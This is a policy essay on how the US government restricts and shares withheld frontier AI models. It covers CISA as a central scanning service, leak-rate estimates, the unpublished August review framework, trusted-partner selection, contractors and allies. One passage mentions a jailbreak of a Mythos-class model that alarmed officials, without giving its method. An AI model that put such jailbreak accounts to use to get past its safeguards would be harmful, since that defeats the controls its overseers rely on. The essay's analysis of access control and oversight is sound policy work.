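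CISA is a natural choice because it already has this role in other security work. According to CISA's *Securing Federal Networks*, hackers once spent months inside several civilian agencies' networks before anyone detected them. Some agencies had noticed early signs, but no one had enough data to connect them. A May 2021 executive order then gave CISA more power as the operational lead for civilian networks.

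In such a service, an agency lets the team examine its code or network. The team runs the model, checks whether each flaw is real, and sends the agency a description and perhaps a repair. The agency's own staff never log in to the model. They can leak the reports they receive, but those cover only the agency's own systems and lose most of their value once the agency repairs the flaws.

CISA has not published the size of the team. A generous assumption is 250 accounts, about the number of new employees the whole agency was preparing to bring in (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users at about the same time (Fortune, 2026), or 6,800 times as many. At Grimes's lowest rate of four leakers per million people a year, 250 users would produce one leak in a thousand years, and 1.7 million would produce about seven every year.

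This understates the small team's risk, because a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to recruit its members. At the rate estimated for Los Alamos, around 300 per million people a year, the 250 would produce a leak about every 13 years. That leak would also be worse than most, because the team would have the unfiltered model and know the flaws in many agencies' systems. Even so, the difference in frequency is very large. The central team cannot reduce the risk from the developer's own suppliers, through whom outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April.

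The main drawback of a central team is delay. By April 2026 CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, according to Axios. Nick Andersen, its acting director, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The autumn hiring should help, but agencies may still have to wait while attackers examine the same systems. A list of unrepaired flaws across the whole civilian government would also be an excellent target, so CISA would need to store each agency's findings separately and delete them after repair.

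The arrangement works well for tasks that produce a result someone can hand over, but poorly for an intelligence analyst, who may need to ask twenty questions, each depending on the last answer, about material that CISA has no right to see.

### What the order of 2 June requires

The White House order of 2 June includes some of these measures. It lets developers give the federal government early access to a covered frontier model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The insider-risk requirements would presumably include vetting and monitoring the officials who handle the model, and the use requirements would limit what they may do with it. But the order leaves officials to work out the details in a voluntary framework.

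The requirements apply only to early access, which lasts at most 30 days. An agency still using the model six months later would need other terms, most likely in a contract. A contract also matters for enforcement, because the order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. If officials mishandled a model, its developer could refuse to supply the next one but could not sue under the order.

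### The August framework and Gold Eagle

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Almost all public information about its access rules comes from an Axios report that day, which relied on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. Axios said that during the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", the models would be kept in high-security environments, and detailed logs would record who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

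Axios did not specify whose employees the rule would limit. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examined it. If that is right, the rule limits internal deployment at the company and places no known cap on officials' use. If it instead restricts government staff, it would be a real obstacle to a rollout during those 30 days. Without the rule's text, there is no way to tell which reading is right.

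The review can avoid creating another copy of the weights if the high-security environments belong to the developer. Government environments would probably require a new copy, and several agencies might each want their own.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether they might include foreign governments. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not reveal who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished in September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

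Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, replied that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. His argument mostly holds for access rules. Attackers could use details of a particular server room, but they would gain little from learning that users' names are logged. And unless the rules are public, outsiders can't check whether officials follow them.

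Gold Eagle is a programme related to the review framework, though some coverage conflates the two. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a request for government records, treats them separately and calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. It is probably therefore the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order directed the Treasury to form, to coordinate scanning for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Protect Democracy asked for the terms on which companies take part and the legal authority behind the review framework.

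Gold Eagle may also help decide who gets models. Quartz (2026), relaying CNBC, described it as a central government body with authority over which partners join a new model's rollout. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. These reports concern outside partners and describe no limit on how many officials may use a model, so the government may have tightened control over partners' access without restricting its own.

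### Pressure to widen access

Access limits have to hold up under pressure from the agencies they restrict. The Treasury was already negotiating for Mythos in April, and by June agency technology chiefs were complaining about the White House's handling of the model. But according to Washington Technology, some mainly wanted direction on how to scan for flaws, while others wanted to know why they had no access. A central service could satisfy the first group without giving them accounts.

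The intelligence agencies will be harder to satisfy. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models. Defense One pointed out that "access" could have meant use through a company's service, a copy inside a government environment or permission to test classified networks. These carry very different risks. About two weeks later David Imbordino, the agency's cybersecurity chief, spoke of using AI to get "to the nuggets" in its data faster, according to Defense One, which is everyday work for many people. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command also have a task force on how to deploy commercial models safely on networks with the highest classification, according to The Decoder, citing Politico. Its existence suggests that officials take the security problem seriously and expect to deploy the models.

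Rules that treat delay as failure add to the pressure. NSPM-11 calls for the best models to be available "without delay", so a manager who follows it has more to fear from a slow rollout than from granting too many accounts. Defense One reported that CISA received Mythos Preview before the White House had set clear parameters for using it. Constantin's article on GenAI.mil quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalling that potential users had found the rules unclear before the platform became widely used, "so we just blew through that". Michael may only have meant that the department cleared up the confusion, though this is an odd way for a senior official to talk about rules.

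However, public release has ended at least one limit before internal pressure could. According to Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, and said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model to the public in July and to federal customers, through its government-approved service, in August, so most officials waited longer than the public did.

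Anthropic has estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months. If that is right, limits on any one model need to hold for about two years at most, which makes them easier to maintain than they may seem. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park kept their secret from the public for almost three decades. But each new model needs its own period of restricted access, and an agency used to broad access to the last model may not accept a short list of users for the next.

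### How intelligence sharing widened after September 2001

American intelligence agencies similarly began sharing information more widely after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Investigators concluded that technical and policy barriers had limited sharing between agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011) recounts. In 2004 Congress directed agencies by law to share more, and the Defense Department opened databases so that troops in the field could search them quickly.

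In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army private, gave a large part of that material to WikiLeaks. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, admitted at a Senate hearing the following March that the department "took a risk" by making information so easy to reach, according to Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011). In *Statement of Ranking Member Susan M. Collins* (2011), Senator Collins, who had co-sponsored the 2004 law, blamed an "astonishing lack of management and technical controls" for the alleged theft of some 260,000 diplomatic cables and 90,000 intelligence documents, and warned against a "knee-jerk retreat" from sharing.

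Collins had a point, because better controls might have caught one person copying hundreds of thousands of files. But the department had widened access years before it had those controls. That order is the part most likely to be repeated with AI, because a department can open a database with one decision but needs years of dull, expensive work to monitor it properly.

The department remained committed to sharing information after the leak. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, Takai and Ferguson (2011) promised to secure classified networks while still "ensuring that information is shared effectively". The State Department went further and stopped sending its cables to the Pentagon database involved in the leak (Serbu, Federal News Network). Snowden later took documents from a network that the whole intelligence community used.

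After that second loss, a panel that President Obama had asked to review surveillance recommended narrowing access again, to something close to the old need-to-know rule. The panel, the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, published its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, in 2013, twelve years after the attacks. According to the official summary, which the news site Scoop reproduced, the panel wanted "Work-Related Access" to classified information and software that controls what people can do with a file after they open it.

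The precedent does not fit a withheld model perfectly. Intelligence analysts had to see each other's files to connect them, whereas CISA can find a flaw in another agency's code without giving that agency the model. The attacks had also made it very hard for any official to defend withholding information, and no comparable failure has yet discredited limits on AI models. If hackers badly damaged a department that had asked for Mythos and been refused, officials might drop the limits within a month.

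### Signs that limits are holding or eroding

Several facts would show which way things are going. The table compares them with what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| What to watch | Limits are holding if | Limits are eroding if | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for the unfiltered model | Each has a named user, a task and an end date | They come automatically with a job or a network login | Known users are mostly specialist teams; no totals |
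| Removals from the list | Accounts close when a task ends | The total only rises | Nothing |
| Copies of the weights | A few sites serve several agencies | Each classified network gets its own | Pentagon plans frontier models on secret networks, but has not said whether they include withheld ones |
| Discovery of misuse | The operator finds it first | Journalists or victims find it first | Journalists apparently alerted Anthropic in April |
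| Terms of access | An outside auditor can check them | Agencies grant exceptions in secret | Framework unpublished as of mid-October |

The number of users removed is probably the most revealing figure. Any agency can start with a short list of users, but the NSA's count of privileged users rose steadily in the year after Snowden's leaks, while the agency was trying to reduce it. An inspector general could publish yearly totals of accounts opened and closed without naming a user or describing a task. The government used to publish similar totals for security clearances.

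## What internal use implies for the public, industry and allies

If access limits fail and a million officials and contractors end up using a withheld model, people outside the government will ask why they can't have it too. Many would conclude that secrecy is no longer a good reason to refuse them.

1. The government keeps the model from the public because some people would do serious harm with it.
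2. With a million users inside the government, some of those people will get it anyway.
3. Refusing everyone else therefore prevents little harm, while honest users go without a useful tool.
4. A refusal that prevents little harm at a high cost is unjustified.

The argument is weakest where it goes from "some" dangerous people getting the model to the refusal preventing "little" harm. Suppose 2,000 criminal groups would attack with the model if they could, and leaked logins give 20 of them access for a few weeks. The refusal still stops the other 1,980. But some attackers do more harm than others. WannaCry and NotPetya, the worst attacks to use a stolen NSA tool, have both been linked to states, and a state is more likely than a street gang to recruit an official. Leaks from government use could therefore undo much of the protection against spies while leaving most of the protection against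 ordinary crime. If someone published the weights, the refusal would stop almost nobody and the argument would hold.

### Vetted users and anonymous ones

Defenders of the refusal can reply that a million vetted users differ from a million anonymous ones. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a million officials would include about four leakers a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 10,000 anonymous users wanted to attack someone. A million of them would include 100 would-be attackers, who would have their own accounts and wouldn't need to corrupt an official first.

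The vetting and logging of government users is a good reason to refuse strangers, but a poor reason to refuse outsiders who would pass the same checks. A clearance doesn't show that a contractor's junior analyst is more trustworthy than a bank's security engineer. If the bank accepts the same vetting and logging, it has a much stronger claim to access than the general public. Every extra organisation does add risk, but officials would still have to explain why the contractor's access justifies that risk more than the bank's.

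### Closing accounts instead of opening them

A leaky rollout is also a reason to give the model to fewer officials. An agency can end most of the loss by closing hosted accounts, whereas opening the model to everyone would make the loss larger and harder to reverse. Giving fewer officials access would also address critics' fair complaint that a government shouldn't call a model too dangerous for 120 companies and then hand it to a million staff. Small red teams used Mythos to find weaknesses in classified systems, so restricting access need not sacrifice the main defensive benefit.

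Limiting access to fewer accounts concentrates power. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. Conner gives no evidence that anyone has considered this. Still, a similar danger exists inside the government, where a president's allies could target their opponents with a tool that finds software flaws. Fifty hand-picked officials are less likely to include someone who objects than a department of 100,000, so restricting access, which makes leaks rarer, could also make abuse easier to hide.

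Conner wants Congress to consider letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with oversight through mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Inspectors could apply similar checks to officials' own use of the model without anyone else getting access to it.

### Risks without the benefits of release

The most serious complaint about a broad rollout is that it could bring some of the risks of release without benefits such as testing by outsiders. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days, so independent experts had had a chance to try it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and more than 100 people signed it, according to SC Media. The signatories described Mythos-class models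 as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In their view, the jailbreak that had alarmed officials only allowed secure code review, which GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could also do.

The signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). These executives know what defenders need, though they also wanted their own tools back. The signatories argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. But if other models were nearly as good, defenders lost little beyond the time it took to switch. Comparing the models therefore gives better evidence against the government's alarm than for the claim that defenders couldn't manage without Mythos. Outsiders could not have made such a comparison for a model that only officials had used.

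Defence for everyone is another benefit. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies warned in August of attacks on hospitals and water treatment plants, in an open letter that OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They asked frontier developers to give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents, along with funding and training, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A developer could grant this emergency access without a public release.

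An agency can provide some of this defence by itself. If its team finds a flaw in widely used software and tells the maker, everyone who installs the fix benefits. That benefit is lost if officials keep the flaw secret to use for spying. But a small hospital with a badly configured network needs someone to examine that network, and a model that only the agency can use won't help unless the agency sends a team.

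### The government's case in 2026

Officials had reasonable grounds for caution. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed Washington by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon. Yet Sacks conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledged in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that tests of the model could not capture every way people might use it or combine it with other tools.

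OpenAI limited its initial launch on 26 June to about 20 customers at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the public waited about two weeks. Ordinary users lost little in that time, and OpenAI could keep testing its safeguards.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI sells those tools, so it had a commercial reason to object, but defenders are still worse off without them. It objected to officials limiting which customers a company can serve, and did not argue that officials' own use of a model entitles everyone else to it. It accepted the preview as the best route to a general launch.

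The dispute over extending Mythos to about 70 more companies was partly about computing power. Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". Without figures for Anthropic's capacity, outsiders can't tell who was right. A shortage would justify giving the government priority, but only until capacity grew. It would also be a reason not to roll the model out across whole agencies, which would use far more computing power than a few security teams.

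By July, Sacks was worried about too much restriction. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had matched or beaten Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. One benchmark doesn't prove that Kimi K3 was as good at hacking as the US models. But a foreign model of equal ability would weaken the case for withholding a model from the public much more than an internal rollout would, because attackers could use it without help from an agency insider.

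### How officials choose trusted partners

Developers previously chose their trusted partners themselves. The June order lets them "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. When CNBC's sources said in July that the government was taking over the selection, a White House official denied that the government approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

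Accounts of the GPT-5.6 preview differ on how much control the government had over who took part. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while AsiaOne described them as customers the administration had approved. Telling officials about a list gives them much less power than letting them veto names on it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but outsiders did not know how to join. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

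Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Protect Democracy asked for the names of participating companies in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump took a close personal interest in companies' political donations, and worried that money might influence how officials treated AI companies. The request identifies no donation that bought access. Published criteria would at least give a rejected company a way to show that officials had treated it differently from a rival.

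More than two dozen groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump in September to publish the review framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that security might justify withholding some portions, but wanted to see the standards, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needed the text to write its own rules. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, filed a separate records request and called such final agency decisions "textbook public records", as Mitchell reported.

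These people could all support withholding the models from the public and still want to see the rule behind the refusal. An essay in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the June restrictions. It argues that even a sound technical case requires a structured process, and that the government instead took one company's word over another's.

### Whether early access favours contractors

A contractor with a withheld model can probably do some work much more cheaply than a rival without it. Booz Allen's analyst finished a large review in twelve days with Mythos Preview. If the firm's usual team would have been four people working 60 days each, the review would have taken 240 days of labour without the model. The true saving is probably smaller, because the firm made the comparison itself and other staff still have to repair the flaws, but even a fraction of the apparent saving could decide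 a competitive bid.

How long the advantage lasts depends on the kind of access. A head start of 30 days may be over before an agency has finished evaluating bids. A contractor whose staff use the model through an agency's rollout for two years has time to train people and build products around it. The agency can forbid those staff to use its accounts for other clients, but they will still know which methods worked. To keep competition fair, the agency could promise the model to whichever firm wins a contract, so that all bidders can assume they will have it when they price the work. Bidders would still differ in experience, so the agency might also let them try the model under supervision before they bid.

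In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence institute RUSI suggests that giving the government early access can help a developer win contracts and keep rivals out. Smaller developers may also have less warning of what officials want. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left them and open-source companies out of its August preview. Nvidia, a major developer of open-weight models, did attend, according to Axios, so the division was not simply between open and closed developers. The review framework exempted open-weight models at the time, which reduced the immediate disadvantage, but officials were considering whether to include them.

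### Allies inside and outside the network

An agency-wide rollout could give allies access to the model without anyone deciding to do so. If British or Australian officers have accounts on a US-run network, the agency must either give them the model or separate them from American colleagues doing the same work. Under the directive of 12 June, an allied officer would have needed a licence regardless of clearance. The letter two weeks later let foreign employees of listed organisations use Mythos 5, but an officer employed by an allied ministry would have qualified only if that ministry was listed.

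An allied officer with an account is an insider for security purposes. The officer could lend out a login or pass on exploits, as an American could, and the agency would rely partly on another government's vetting, as the Manhattan Project did with Klaus Fuchs. The officer's country could still have no wider access, leaving its hospitals and companies unable to use the model. According to Conner, it was still unclear in October whether the August framework bars sharing models with foreign governments.

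The June shutdown showed allies that their users could lose an American model overnight. Hurel warns that this encourages governments to build their own models or rely on open ones, and points to a planned British "sovereign" model whose backers include the defence company BAE Systems. Lawfare reported that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. This rise is weak evidence about how governments reacted, because it began long before June and developers may have chosen the models mainly because they are cheap.

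Hurel's better comparison is with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law. A published American rule could specify which allied staff may use a withheld model and what would lead Washington to end their access. Allies could then decide whether to depend on the model for work that can't stop suddenly.
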